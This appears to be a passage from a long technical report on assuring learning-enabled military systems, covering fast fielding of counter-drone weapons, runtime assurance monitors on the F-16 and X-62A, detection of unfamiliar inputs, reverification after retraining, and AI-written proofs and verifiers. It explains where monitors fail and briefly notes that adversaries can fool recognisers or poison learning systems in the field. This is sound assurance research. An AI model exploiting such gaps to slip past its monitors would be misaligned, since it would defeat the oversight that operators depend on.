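The Pentagon's leaders argue for speed. A spokesperson for its counter-drone task force said that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). Hegseth concluded from Ukraine that the side with a system built to adapt has the advantage in war. He plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, due by October 2027, in which soldiers and engineers would change equipment in rapid cycles close to the front (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

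The argument for fielding a weapon without waiting for tests is strong, and a simple calculation shows when it holds. Suppose ten drones attack a base every month and its present defences stop half of them, so 60 get through in a year. A new weapon should stop 70%, which would reduce the number to 36. But it may have a flaw that the enemy can exploit, in which case it will stop only 20%, and 96 will get through. A year of testing would show whether it has the flaw. Fielding the weapon at once would stop 24 more drones during that year if it works and 36 fewer if it doesn't, so it is the better choice as long as the chance of a flaw is below 40%.

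If the crew would instead notice the flaw within a month and go back to the old defences, the flaw would cause only three extra hits, and fielding the weapon at once would be better unless the chance of a flaw is above 89%. The choice depends most on how quickly people can see that the weapon has failed and whether they have something to go back to. The calculation leaves out friendly aircraft that the weapon might shoot down and the possibility that a clever enemy would save the flaw for a large attack.

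Counter-drone defence suits rapid fielding because a drone that gets through is hard to overlook. Target selection is unsuitable for it because an officer who approves a strike on a wrongly identified warehouse may never learn what was inside. The directive partly reflects this difference by exempting supervised weapons from the senior review when they defend staffed bases against drones. Any delays in fielding those weapons must therefore come mostly from other procedures.

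Haste also carries military risks. US Senator Gallego (2026), a Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of any revision of Directive 3000.09 that "compresses test, evaluation, verification, and validation". According to DefenseScoop, Gallego warned that strikes on friendly troops or civilians could lead host countries to deny access to their bases and airspace. An enemy who knows this has a reason to trick a hastily fielded system into causing such an incident. Kane and Chaudhry add that operators stop using systems they have no grounds to trust, so fielding those systems early gains nothing.

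Both sides could accept combat use as a source of evidence, since it supplies the real enemy and conditions that peacetime trials lack. But it works as a test only if somebody finds out after each strike what the target really was and records it. Targets that the system failed to propose are harder to record because nobody goes back to look for them, so a combat record will tend to measure precision and leave recall unknown. Directive 3000.09 already requires the armed services to monitor weapons in service and to collect data when the test director asks for it, though the director now has about half as many staff as before.

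Nguyen and Horowitz point out in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that NSPM-11 leaves responsibility for AI within the military chain of command, not with outside regulators. Armed forces have always worked this way, and a commander who answers for a weapon has a strong reason to ask how well it works. But when a new model enters service within 30 days of its release, there may not yet be anyone who can tell the commander how well it works.

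## Can a system be used safely when its function has not been verified?

It can if a simpler system is able to take over before the unverified one does any harm. Engineers call this runtime assurance. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe it as a filter between a controller and the vehicle it steers. It has four parts:

- The primary controller does the task. It may be a neural network that nobody has verified.
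- The backup controller does something much simpler, such as braking to a stop.
- The safe set contains states from which the backup can keep the vehicle out of trouble indefinitely.
- The monitor predicts where each command would take the vehicle, and passes the command on only if the vehicle would still be in the safe set.

The safe set is usually smaller than the set of states in which nothing bad has happened yet. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but it can no longer stop in time. A monitor therefore has to act before a violation occurs.

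### Why the proof holds whatever the network outputs

Let *x* be the vehicle's state, *u* the network's command, and *F*(*x*, *u*) the state one step later. The switching rule is

> if *F*(*x*, *u*) lies in the safe set, apply *u*; otherwise apply the backup's command.

Suppose the vehicle starts in the safe set. If the monitor passes the network's command, the next state is in the safe set because the monitor has checked it. If the monitor rejects the command, the next state is still in the safe set because engineers chose a set that the vehicle never leaves under the backup's control. The vehicle is therefore in the safe set after every step, by the same kind of induction that proved the sorting routine correct.

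The proof doesn't depend on how the network chose *u*, so it also holds for random commands, and a larger network doesn't make it harder. The Robotarium, a laboratory that lets people control a swarm of small robots over the internet, relies on this. Its operators cannot verify all the code that users send in, so they run it behind a filter that prevents collisions. The user is responsible for whether the robots then behave as intended.

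Engineers can work out the safe set in advance for simple vehicles, but for complex ones the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre from the predicted state. It checks that the vehicle avoids every hazard and ends in a state known to be safe, such as parked at the roadside or, for an aircraft, flying in a circle free of hazards. Even the backup can be unverified, because if its latest plan fails the check, the vehicle follows the last plan that passed.

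Switching straight to the backup can be abrupt. Some filters instead compute the permitted command closest to the one the network proposed, so a car might slow gently before it has to brake hard.

### A car approaching an obstacle

Suppose a car travels at no more than 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², and its brakes take effect 0.1 seconds after the monitor intervenes. If *v* is the car's speed, *t* the delay and *b* the braking rate, the distance it needs is

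> *vt* + *v*²/(2*b*) = 20 × 0.1 + 20²/(2 × 5) = 2 + 40 = 42 metres.

The monitor must therefore intervene once a stationary obstacle is 42 metres away. Until then, the network may command full acceleration, as long as a limiter caps the car's speed at 20 m/s. At 10 m/s the formula gives 11 metres, or 11.6 if the car might still be accelerating at 3 m/s² during the delay. A real monitor would add a margin, because a car that starts to stop at these distances comes to rest exactly at the obstacle.

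The proof depends on the numbers used in it. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 52 metres to stop, and a monitor that waits until the obstacle is 42 metres away would let the car hit it at about 9 m/s. Engineers can deal with this by assuming the weakest braking they expect.

The distance reading is a bigger problem, since it may come from another neural network. If the reading is 10% too high, the monitor intervenes when the obstacle is really 38 metres away, and the car hits it at about 6 m/s. If engineers can guarantee that readings are never more than 10% too high, they can set the monitor to intervene at 46.2 metres. But no margin helps if the network misses the obstacle. The proof still holds for the distances the monitor received, but it no longer shows that the car will stop in time.

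The other limit is that a parked car satisfies the proof, as it did the minimum-distance requirement described earlier. Hobbs and colleagues therefore want monitors to interfere as little as possible, and suggest measuring how long the backup is in control. Frequent interventions suggest that the network is bad or the monitor is too cautious. Zero time under backup control is less informative, because a parked car would also achieve it.

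A monitor also adds parts that can fail or be attacked. Hobbs and colleagues advise against using a monitor where a simple controller would meet the requirements. They also regard runtime assurance as a way to increase confidence in safety, not as a substitute for some confidence in the primary controller.

### Who checks the monitor?

The monitor and its switch are usually small conventional programs, so engineers can verify them with the methods that worked for seL4. NASA writes some of its monitors for experimental drones and rovers in Copilot, a language that compiles to C. Scott, Perez and colleagues built a tool that tries to prove that the C code raises the same alarms as the original monitor for every possible sequence of inputs (*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, 2025).

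The project took just under a year and exposed several bugs in the compiler. For example, the C version of a function that returns the sign of a number gave 1 for zero instead of 0. A monitor that used this function to tell whether a car was moving towards an obstacle could have treated a stationary car as approaching.

Scott and colleagues note that this proof does not show whether the monitor enforces the property that people intended. If an engineer enters 32 metres instead of 42, the code will compile correctly and enforce the wrong distance.

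### Ground-collision avoidance on fighter aircraft

The best-known example in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter, where the primary controller is a human pilot. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

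The system continually predicts the path of this recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. It takes over when the predicted path, with a safety buffer, would touch the ground. Its designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

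To find out when an intervention counts as unnecessary, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, engineers decided that an intervention is acceptable if the aircraft was less than 1.5 seconds from the point at which it would scrape the ground even with the automatic recovery.

According to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, 103 test flights up to autumn 2010 included 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. By the 3/*p* rule, this rules out a failure rate above about one in 560, if the tests were independent and resembled real emergencies. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. These saves are strong evidence that the system works, but calculating its success rate also requires the number of crashes it failed to prevent. Aviation Week's *U.S.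 Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy plans to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

Auto GCAS protects against collisions with the ground only where its map and navigation are accurate. Its requirements also forbid it to intervene during landing or refuelling, at very low speed, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. It cannot detect whether the pilot is attacking the right target, so preventing that mistake depends on training and other checks.

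### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test experimental software in flight. Between December 2022 and September 2023, it made 21 test flights for a DARPA programme on air combat. In some of these flights, a machine-learning pilot fought mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software during the campaign.

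Safety pilots on board could disconnect the AI at any time but never had to during the dogfights. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart, which left a pilot little time to take over. The team had prepared for this by testing defensive manoeuvres first.

The aircraft also has what its operators call a safety trip system. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said that the design let the team change a learned pilot after one flight and fly the new version within hours, without airworthiness or safety problems. A large practical benefit of runtime assurance is that engineers can find out in flight whether the software works without first having to show that it does.

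The flights provide much less evidence about how well the learned pilots fight. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that officials declined to say how often the AI had won and said the purpose was to show that such software can be tested safely. Even if all 21 flights had been dogfights with identical software, the absence of takeovers would only rule out a takeover rate above 13% per flight. Because the software changed constantly, the flights support an even weaker conclusion.

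The 2026 tests were closer to a real mission. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) describes the aircraft using an infrared sensor to steer itself into position to intercept a T-38 jet. A monitor with reliable positions for both aircraft could keep them a minimum distance apart, but it could not establish from those positions that the T-38 was the right aircraft to intercept.

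An uncrewed combat aircraft has no safety pilot, and an enemy may jam its link to a remote operator, so its backup has to work automatically. ASTM's standard for runtime assurance on uncrewed aircraft, published in 2017 and revised in 2021, allows for several backups on one aircraft, for example to avoid the ground, other aircraft and forbidden airspace. These backups can conflict. One experimental design deals with the most critical danger first, as a human pilot would, so it might climb over a hill even if that takes the aircraft into forbidden airspace.

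### Functions without a safe fallback

A monitor can keep a drone inside its permitted area because satellite navigation gives the drone's position, the boundary is a list of coordinates, and the drone can turn back before it reaches the boundary. The monitor does not need to identify anything in the drone's camera images.

Now suppose the drone has to decide whether the vehicle ahead is an ambulance. The monitor could catch a wrong label only by solving the recognition task itself. A monitor can prevent a weapon from firing outside a given area, but the choice of target inside that area still depends on the network.

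Haugh and colleagues argued in 2018 that monitoring would have to cover a system's decisions as well as its physical limits. Monitoring decisions is harder than checking speed against a fixed number, because it requires a definition of a wrong decision.

Some functions also lack a harmless default. A car can usually stop, but a warship that detects an incoming object may be destroyed if it holds fire and may shoot down an airliner if it doesn't. Neither choice is always safe, and choosing correctly requires identifying the object. A vehicle that searches for mines can cautiously report every object as a mine. This avoids missing a mine but, like parking the car, does not do the job.

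### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can sometimes detect an unusual input without having the correct answer. This is called out-of-distribution detection. A typical detector scores how much an image differs from the training images and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The vehicle can then slow down or request human help.

The threshold is a compromise. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of ordinary frames, a camera that takes 30 frames a second will produce a false alarm about every three seconds. Requiring several flagged frames in a row reduces false alarms but delays the response to a real alarm.

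Detecting unfamiliar inputs is also different from detecting errors. A network may label an unusual ambulance correctly, and it may mistake a plain white ambulance for one of the many white delivery vans in its training data. The second case is more dangerous because the image looks ordinary, so the detector does not flag it.

Leahy and colleagues add that neither these detectors nor runtime monitors are designed to identify when a system's model of itself or its surroundings no longer matches reality. If a car's brakes wear out, every camera image may still look familiar even though the car can no longer brake at the 5 m/s² assumed in the safety proof.

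### Can several recognisers or an abstain option help?

Combining recognisers can reduce errors, but by how much depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose two networks each classify a vehicle as an ambulance or not, and each is wrong 1% of the time. The system gives an answer only when they agree.

| | Both wrong | Disagree, so abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 0.01% | 1.98% |
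| Half of each network's errors coincide | 0.5% | 1% |

A second network makes undetected mistakes 100 times rarer if its errors are independent of the first network's, but only halves them if half of the errors coincide. Adding more networks doesn't help with an image that all of them get wrong, such as one of an ambulance covered in mud.

Programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same inputs, and networks trained on the same images probably do too. Engineers can measure how often both networks fail together by running them on the same labelled images, but to confirm that this happens in fewer than one case in 10,000, they need about 30,000 images without a shared error. An enemy will also look for images that fool both networks.

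Different kinds of sensor should be less likely to fail at the same time. Fog that blinds a camera may have little effect on radar, so radar is a good check on whether something is in the road. But radar doesn't pick up the markings that identify an ambulance, so it is a poor way to tell whether the object is one.

A single network can also abstain when its confidence is low. Suppose it gets 200 of 10,000 vehicles wrong, and 150 of those errors are among its 500 least confident answers. If it abstains on those 500, its error rate falls from 2% to about 0.5% of the answers it still gives. This works only if confidence is a good guide to accuracy. The experimental Air Force program described earlier, which was highly confident even when it was usually wrong, would seldom have abstained.

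*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends that perception components report "unknown" when their assumptions fail, so that the rest of the system does not treat a guess as a fact. The system then needs a sensible way to respond. A reconnaissance drone can circle and take another picture, or send the image to an analyst. A ship's defences may have only seconds to act, and in that time reporting "unknown" has the same effect as deciding not to fire.

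## What happens to the evidence when the system is retrained or keeps learning?

A drone that often reports "unknown" gives its developers a reason to retrain it on the images it could not classify. Retraining changes the network's weights, and most of the evidence described so far is about one particular set of weights. A verifier computes its bounds from those weights, and a test record shows how a network with those weights behaved. After retraining, the old proof still holds for the old network, but the drone no longer uses that network.

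A patch to ordinary software usually alters a few functions, and engineers can work out which other parts depend on them. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) notes that most updates to a network instead shift the weights across one or more whole layers. Changing even one weight can affect the output for many inputs. In the two-input network used earlier to explain verification, the output is *h*₁ + *h*₂, where *h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂). Raising the weight on *h*₁ from 1 to 1.1 changes the output wherever *x*₁ + *x*₂ is positive, which is half of all allowed inputs. Similarly, retraining a detector on pictures of snow can change how it labels pictures of deserts.

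### When the weights change

Retraining between missions leaves engineers the most options, because they can produce a new version in the laboratory, freeze it, and repeat every proof and test before anyone uses it. The obstacle is the time and computing power this takes. Ugare and colleagues note that verifiers normally start from scratch after even a slight change, so developers still judge new versions mainly by their accuracy on test data.

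Fine-tuning in the field means adjusting a network near where it is used, perhaps overnight after an enemy has repainted its vehicles. The update is often small, but the new dataset is often small too, and there is little time to check the result.

A system that learns during operation keeps changing its weights, so engineers never have a finished version to check before it acts. If 20 vehicles each learn from their own missions, they soon have 20 different networks, and a test of one is weak evidence about the others. DARPA observes that current assurance methods assume a system stops learning once it is deployed.

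### Reusing an earlier proof

A branch-and-bound proof leaves a record of the cases the verifier had to treat separately. IVAN, a tool by Ugare and colleagues, starts from this record when verifying the new network.

Suppose engineers have proved that the output of the two-input network is at most 2.5. The verifier first tried to bound the whole problem and failed. It then split on *h*₁, settled one half, and split the other half on *h*₂. That took five bounding steps, but the three final cases cover every input between them. If retraining changes the output to 1.1*h*₁ + 0.9*h*₂, the verifier can go straight to those cases:

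- If *h*₁ is inactive, the output is 0.9*h*₂, which is at most 1.8.
- If both units are active, the output is 2*x*₁ + 0.2*x*₂, which is at most 2.2.
- If only *h*₁ is active, the output is 1.1(*x*₁ + *x*₂), which is also at most 2.2.

The property still holds, and the proof took three steps instead of five. If retraining had produced 1.5*h*₁ + 0.5*h*₂, checking the same cases would have found a counterexample, because the inputs (1, 1) give 3. Reusing the cases means the verifier doesn't have to search for the right ones again, but it still has to check each one with the new weights.

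On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as verifying from scratch for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for the collision-avoidance networks. The speedup matters less for the collision-avoidance networks now that the best tools settle each of those queries within about two minutes. It can matter a lot for image classifiers, because checking 10,000 test images at up to 1,000 seconds each could take one machine 116 days, and a speedup of 2.4 would cut that to 48.

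This kind of reuse requires a new network with the same architecture and similar weights, as *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) explains. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023), which rechecks old proofs by a different method, also reports savings in most cases when the change is not large. A network retrained from random weights may have nothing useful in common with the old one. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) achieves speedups of up to 1.9 times, but only between related queries about the same network, so they do not carry over to a retrained one.

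The new proof establishes the same property as the old one, no matter how quickly it is produced. If the old proof covered tiny changes to one photograph of a truck, so does the new one.

### Proving a property for a range of weights

Engineers can also prepare for later changes. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) uses interval neural networks, in which each weight is a range instead of a single number. A proof about such a network holds for every choice of weights within the ranges.

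If both output weights in the example lie between 0.75 and 1.25, the output is at most 1.25(*h*₁ + *h*₂). Since *h*₁ + *h*₂ never exceeds 2, the output never exceeds the limit of 2.5. The proof would stay valid even if the network kept learning during a mission, as long as a simple check kept those two weights within that range and the other weights fixed.

Wider ranges leave more room for learning but make the computed bounds looser. For a large network, the ranges that a verifier can handle may be too narrow for the network to learn anything useful. The same paper describes a faster fine-tuning method that changes only the last layer. The earlier layers don't change, so the verifier doesn't have to analyse them again.

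### Proving that two versions behave alike

Another option is to prove that the new network's output always stays within a set amount of the old one's. Bounding the two outputs separately gives a loose bound on their difference. For example, if *h*₁ and *h*₂ each lie between 0 and 2, interval arithmetic puts both *h*₁ + *h*₂ and 1.1*h*₁ + 0.9*h*₂ between 0 and 4, which shows only that they differ by at most 4. Differential verification tracks the difference itself, here 0.1*h*₁ − 0.1*h*₂, which lies between −0.2 and 0.2. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea layer by layer to networks with the same number of layers. The method works best when the networks' weights are similar.

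Such a proof preserves correctness only where the old network was correct. If the old version's distance estimates were within 2 metres of the truth for some set of inputs, and the new version's estimates are always within 0.5 metres of the old ones, then the new estimates are within 2.5 metres of the truth for those inputs. But where the old estimate was 20 metres out, the new one must be at least 19.5 metres out.

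For classifiers, engineers usually care whether the label stays the same. Teuber and colleagues prove that deciding whether two ReLU networks ever disagree on a label is NP-complete. They add that full agreement over a large region is typically impossible to prove because it is false: even pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller, changes some answers. They therefore require agreement only where the old network's confidence is at least δ. At such inputs, its top score must lead every other score by at least

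> ln(δ / (1 − δ)).

When a network gives a label 90% confidence, that label's score leads every other score by at least 2.2. If no score changes by more than 1 between the versions, the lead shrinks by at most 2, so the label stays the same. The tool VeryDiff proved this kind of agreement for more than four times as many benchmark queries as alpha-beta-CROWN.

Like other comparisons with an older version, the agreement test is less useful when retraining is meant to fix the older version's mistakes. If engineers retrained the Air Force's overconfident missile detector, a version that corrected its confident mistakes would fail the test, while one that repeated them could pass.

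Engineers could instead require the new network to agree with the old one only on inputs where they have evidence that the old one was right, and check the new network from scratch on all other inputs. For collision avoidance, they can define both sets of inputs by distances and angles. For a network that takes camera images, they would need to define "images without snow" in terms of pixels, which is as hard as defining a pedestrian that way.

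### Rerunning the old tests

Regression testing means rerunning old test cases on a new version to check whether anything that used to work has stopped working. Overall accuracy can hide such failures. If a detector's score on 10,000 images rises from 95% to 96%, retraining may have corrected 100 errors and added none, or corrected 400 and added 300. Engineers have to compare the two versions' results image by image to tell which.

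These tests take little work when the correct answers are already known. A navy that recorded the sonar images from its 59 detections can run a new classifier on them without laying the mines again. Recordings are less useful for a network that steers. Once the new version turns left where the old one went straight, the recorded images no longer match what its sensors would pick up, so testers need a simulator or a new trial.

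Repeated use also weakens a test. Suppose an inadequate network has a one-in-20 chance of passing. If developers try 20 such networks and the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The secret dataset that the Pentagon's testing manual requires therefore protects against these chance passes only if testers limit the number of attempts or collect new data.

### Updating the assurance case

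An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) warns that learning during operation can invalidate a previously accepted case. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) describes a dynamic assurance case, which adds a numerical measure of confidence to the written argument. The 2020 paper covers how to calculate such a measure but leaves its use in updating the case to future work.

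An explicit argument makes it easier to see what retraining has affected. Suppose the case for an underwater vehicle rests on three claims: its sonar has a range of 50 metres, a verified monitor keeps it off the seabed, and its classifier misses fewer than one mine in 20. Retraining the classifier leaves the evidence for the first two claims intact, but the third needs new evidence.

Data from use can provide some of that support, but only if somebody notices the failures. A missed mine leaves no entry in the vehicle's log. Software that corrects its own errors can also hide them. Tate and colleagues describe how developers of the Boeing 787 made a check for misaligned transponder data part of the routine that handled the error. Nobody monitored that routine during testing, so the developers didn't know how often the data were misaligned or how long the system took to recover.

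### What DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme achieved

Both papers on measuring assurance came out of DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, which aimed to keep assurance up to date as a system and its surroundings change. Vanderbilt University received one of the main contracts in April 2018. It was worth up to $9.9 million and ran for six years and four months, according to HigherGov, a database of government contracts. In *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues wrote that they wanted to make the traditional assurance argument "a dynamic, operational concept". A team led by Collins Aerospace also planned to limit how learned components could adapt while running, according to its page on the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal.

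DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes three demonstrations from the first 18 months:

- A small test aircraft taxied with monitors that detected unusual inputs. It steered around an obstacle, and it stopped when something obscured its camera.
- An Army off-road vehicle followed a planned path around obstacles. It used a learned component, verified against mathematical correctness properties, to tell ground from other objects in its laser scans.
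- An underwater vehicle inspected equipment on the seabed without a map of the area, and needed much less time and energy than before.

Collins later worked on a flight demonstration in which a monitor chose between a neural network's plan for avoiding another aircraft and a backup plan. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, reports that the tests included a deliberately defective network. A separate analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network with a verification tool showed that the aircraft always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but failed to turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

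These results are useful, but they concern monitors and networks whose weights stayed fixed during the test. DARPA's account of the three demonstrations mentions no vehicle that changed its weights during a mission while engineers kept the evidence about its function up to date.

The programme's manager, Sandeep Neema, said in 2020 that important work remained before real-world use, including scaling to larger systems, covering more hazards and tolerating more change in the surroundings. *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* lists public tools, a verification competition and a research community among the programme's products. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, credit the programme with advances in formal methods and monitoring, but say the community still had to work out how these fit into the wider systems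 engineering process. DARPA's programme page links to the tools but gives no final results.

By May 2023, Collins was working on a newer DARPA programme, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), which combines neural networks with explicit rules and logical reasoning. Cofer's slides again include a dynamic assurance case among its methods. A readable rule is easier to check after an update than a set of weights, although the learned part still has to recognise the objects the rule applies to.

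### Licences that widen with experience

In 2016, Tate and colleagues proposed licensing autonomous systems for particular uses, with learning systems in mind. A system would enter service once its licence covered enough missions to be useful, and data from those missions would help to justify a wider licence.

If the system keeps learning, testing continues for as long as it is in use. Regression tests run at regular intervals or after particular events, such as a monitor finding that the system's decisions increasingly differ from the desired ones. The system's licence may then widen or narrow. If it narrows, engineers may be able to reset the system to the version that first entered service. Bakirtzis and colleagues' dynamic certification also allows a system to return to an earlier stage of testing.

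The comparison with a driving licence is weak here because a network trained on new images can get worse at the old ones, while a person who learns to drive on ice rarely forgets what a red light means. A retrained system is partly new, and evidence gathered before retraining can't show which parts have changed.

Suppose one retraining in ten introduces a fault that makes a vehicle miss 20% of mines, and that without the fault it almost never misses. The new version then starts with a 10% chance of having the fault, no matter how long the old version's record is. Eleven detections in a row reduce that chance to below 1%. If the fault raises the miss rate to only 2%, the same reduction takes about 119 detections in a row. The figure of one in ten has to come from experience with earlier retrainings, and it is useful only if the next retraining is similar to them.

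A licence should therefore treat each permission according to the evidence behind it. If a verified monitor keeps a drone inside its permitted area, retraining the image classifier doesn't affect that permission, provided the monitor doesn't use the classifier. The licence should narrow permission to identify targets until the new version has passed its own tests. This is practical when the system is retrained between missions. But if it learns during operation, weekly tests would still leave up to a week of changes unchecked, and an enemy could stage encounters that train it to make mistakes.

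Tate and colleagues concluded in 2016 that progress in testing was "insufficient to support fielding of autonomous systems that have learning capability". Interval networks and faster proof reuse have since helped with narrow properties and small updates, but not with recognising mines or vehicles. Their option of resetting the system would restore the old evidence but undo useful retraining. If a navy had retrained its vehicle to recognise a new type of mine that an enemy had started laying, the reset vehicle would miss those mines again.

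## What changes now that AI can write proofs, verifiers and specifications?

A learning-based system needs new evidence of correctness each time it is retrained. Proofs can take people a lot of work to write, as with seL4, which took 20 person-years, but AI has greatly reduced that work for conventional software.

AI's ability to write proofs improved quickly. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an early trial of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which could complete many complex proof steps alone but needed an expert as "project manager". In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reported that Claude had written the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, largely on its own. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems.

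An AI that makes mistakes can still write reliable proofs because a small program, the proof checker, examines every step. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model produces nonsense, since the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

The largest result for ordinary code came in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

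The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of machine-generated inputs and watch for crashes. Claude turned such tests into proofs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs establish that for any input under 64 megabytes, the test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. An assertion is a condition that programmers write into the code, and the program stops if it is false. The number of possible inputs under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzz test can try only a tiny fraction of them.

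This is a great advance in security, but it doesn't establish functional correctness. A decompression library that returned an empty file for every input would satisfy the property, unless an assertion in the test compared the output with the original file. The project therefore doesn't show that AI can produce 123 proofs like seL4's, which covered the kernel's full function.

People also can't inspect proofs of this size. The proofs in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) would take almost six years to read at one line a second without a break. Reviewers have to concentrate instead on the statement that Claude proved and its assumptions, such as the model of the processor and operating system.

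Those assumptions can hide faults. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how a programmer fuzzed a verified version of the compression library zlib and found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the software that runs Lean programs. The proof covered the library but not the runtime.

Proving properties of the machine code itself removes the need to trust the compiler. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about an entire Linux process running a program compiled for x86, the kind of processor in most PCs and servers. AI models worked on the proof with guidance from human experts.

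Functional faults remain harder to find automatically because the program keeps running. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls these faults logic bugs, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how the software should work. Anthropic's researchers tried four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest worked best. A model can presumably guess many of the rules from a program's names, comments and documentation. These guesses are useful for finding bugs, since a person can check each report, but a poor basis for a proof.

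Autonomous vehicles contain a lot of conventional software that would benefit if proofs took less work. A navy could ask for a correctness proof of the monitor that stops a boat before it hits something, or of the interface between the boat's own systems and another supplier's autonomy software.

### A neural network verifier written by AI

AI can also write the tools that verify neural networks. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak at Stony Brook University used Claude Code to build Vibecheck in two months, and it took second place at VNN-COMP 2026. According to Ladner and colleagues, it combines several established methods, including linear bounds with adjustable slopes, with a fast form of branch and bound that its developers describe as "maybe new".

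Vibecheck solved more than twice as many instances as nnenum, an older verifier entered by the same university. This is partly because nnenum ran without a graphics processor and on only half of the regular benchmarks. Even so, two months of work with an AI coding tool produced a verifier that beat 11 others, several of which came from years of research.

AI coding tools are well suited to building verifiers because the main methods are published, many benchmarks are available from earlier years, and a program can measure whether each change lets the verifier solve more instances. Engineers who need a verifier for an unusual type of network may now be able to have AI build one instead of waiting for a research group to do it.

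None of this helps with choosing what to prove. People proposed the competition's benchmarks, and on most of those benchmarks a better verifier only proves robustness faster or for a larger network.

An AI-written verifier may also contain unnoticed mistakes. The competition found no wrong answers from Vibecheck, but the competition does not check proofs. If verifiers produced proofs that a separate program could check, engineers would not have to trust the verifiers' code, whoever wrote it.

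### When AI writes the specification

In software, specifying what the code should do is often harder than proving that the code does it. Fermat's Last Theorem is the opposite case. It can be stated in one line, but all the difficulty was in the proof: no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> for any *n* above 2. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss a case in which the head of Claude Code asked an AI model to formalise a software package and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real, but argue that such a run does not yet establish whether the code is correct, and that the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models. Tolmach and Klaus work for a verification company, which has an interest in that conclusion, but the evidence supports it.

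AI can also draft specifications. The most widely cited figures on how well it does so come from Planetarium, a benchmark in which a language model translates an English description of a planning task into PDDL, a formal language for such tasks. The benchmark accepts a translation only if it is equivalent to a correct reference translation. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 96.1% of the translations by OpenAI's GPT-4o were well formed but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best model with special training reached 34.2%.

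GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models do much better on at least some tasks. ScienceToStartup, a site that summarises research, reports that Claude Code wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the small programming problems in the CLEVER benchmark. CLEVER's automatic scoring, which requires equivalence to a reference specification, accepted 81.3%, counting only the part of the benchmark that was correct. These results are not directly comparable with Planetarium's because the tasks and languages differ.

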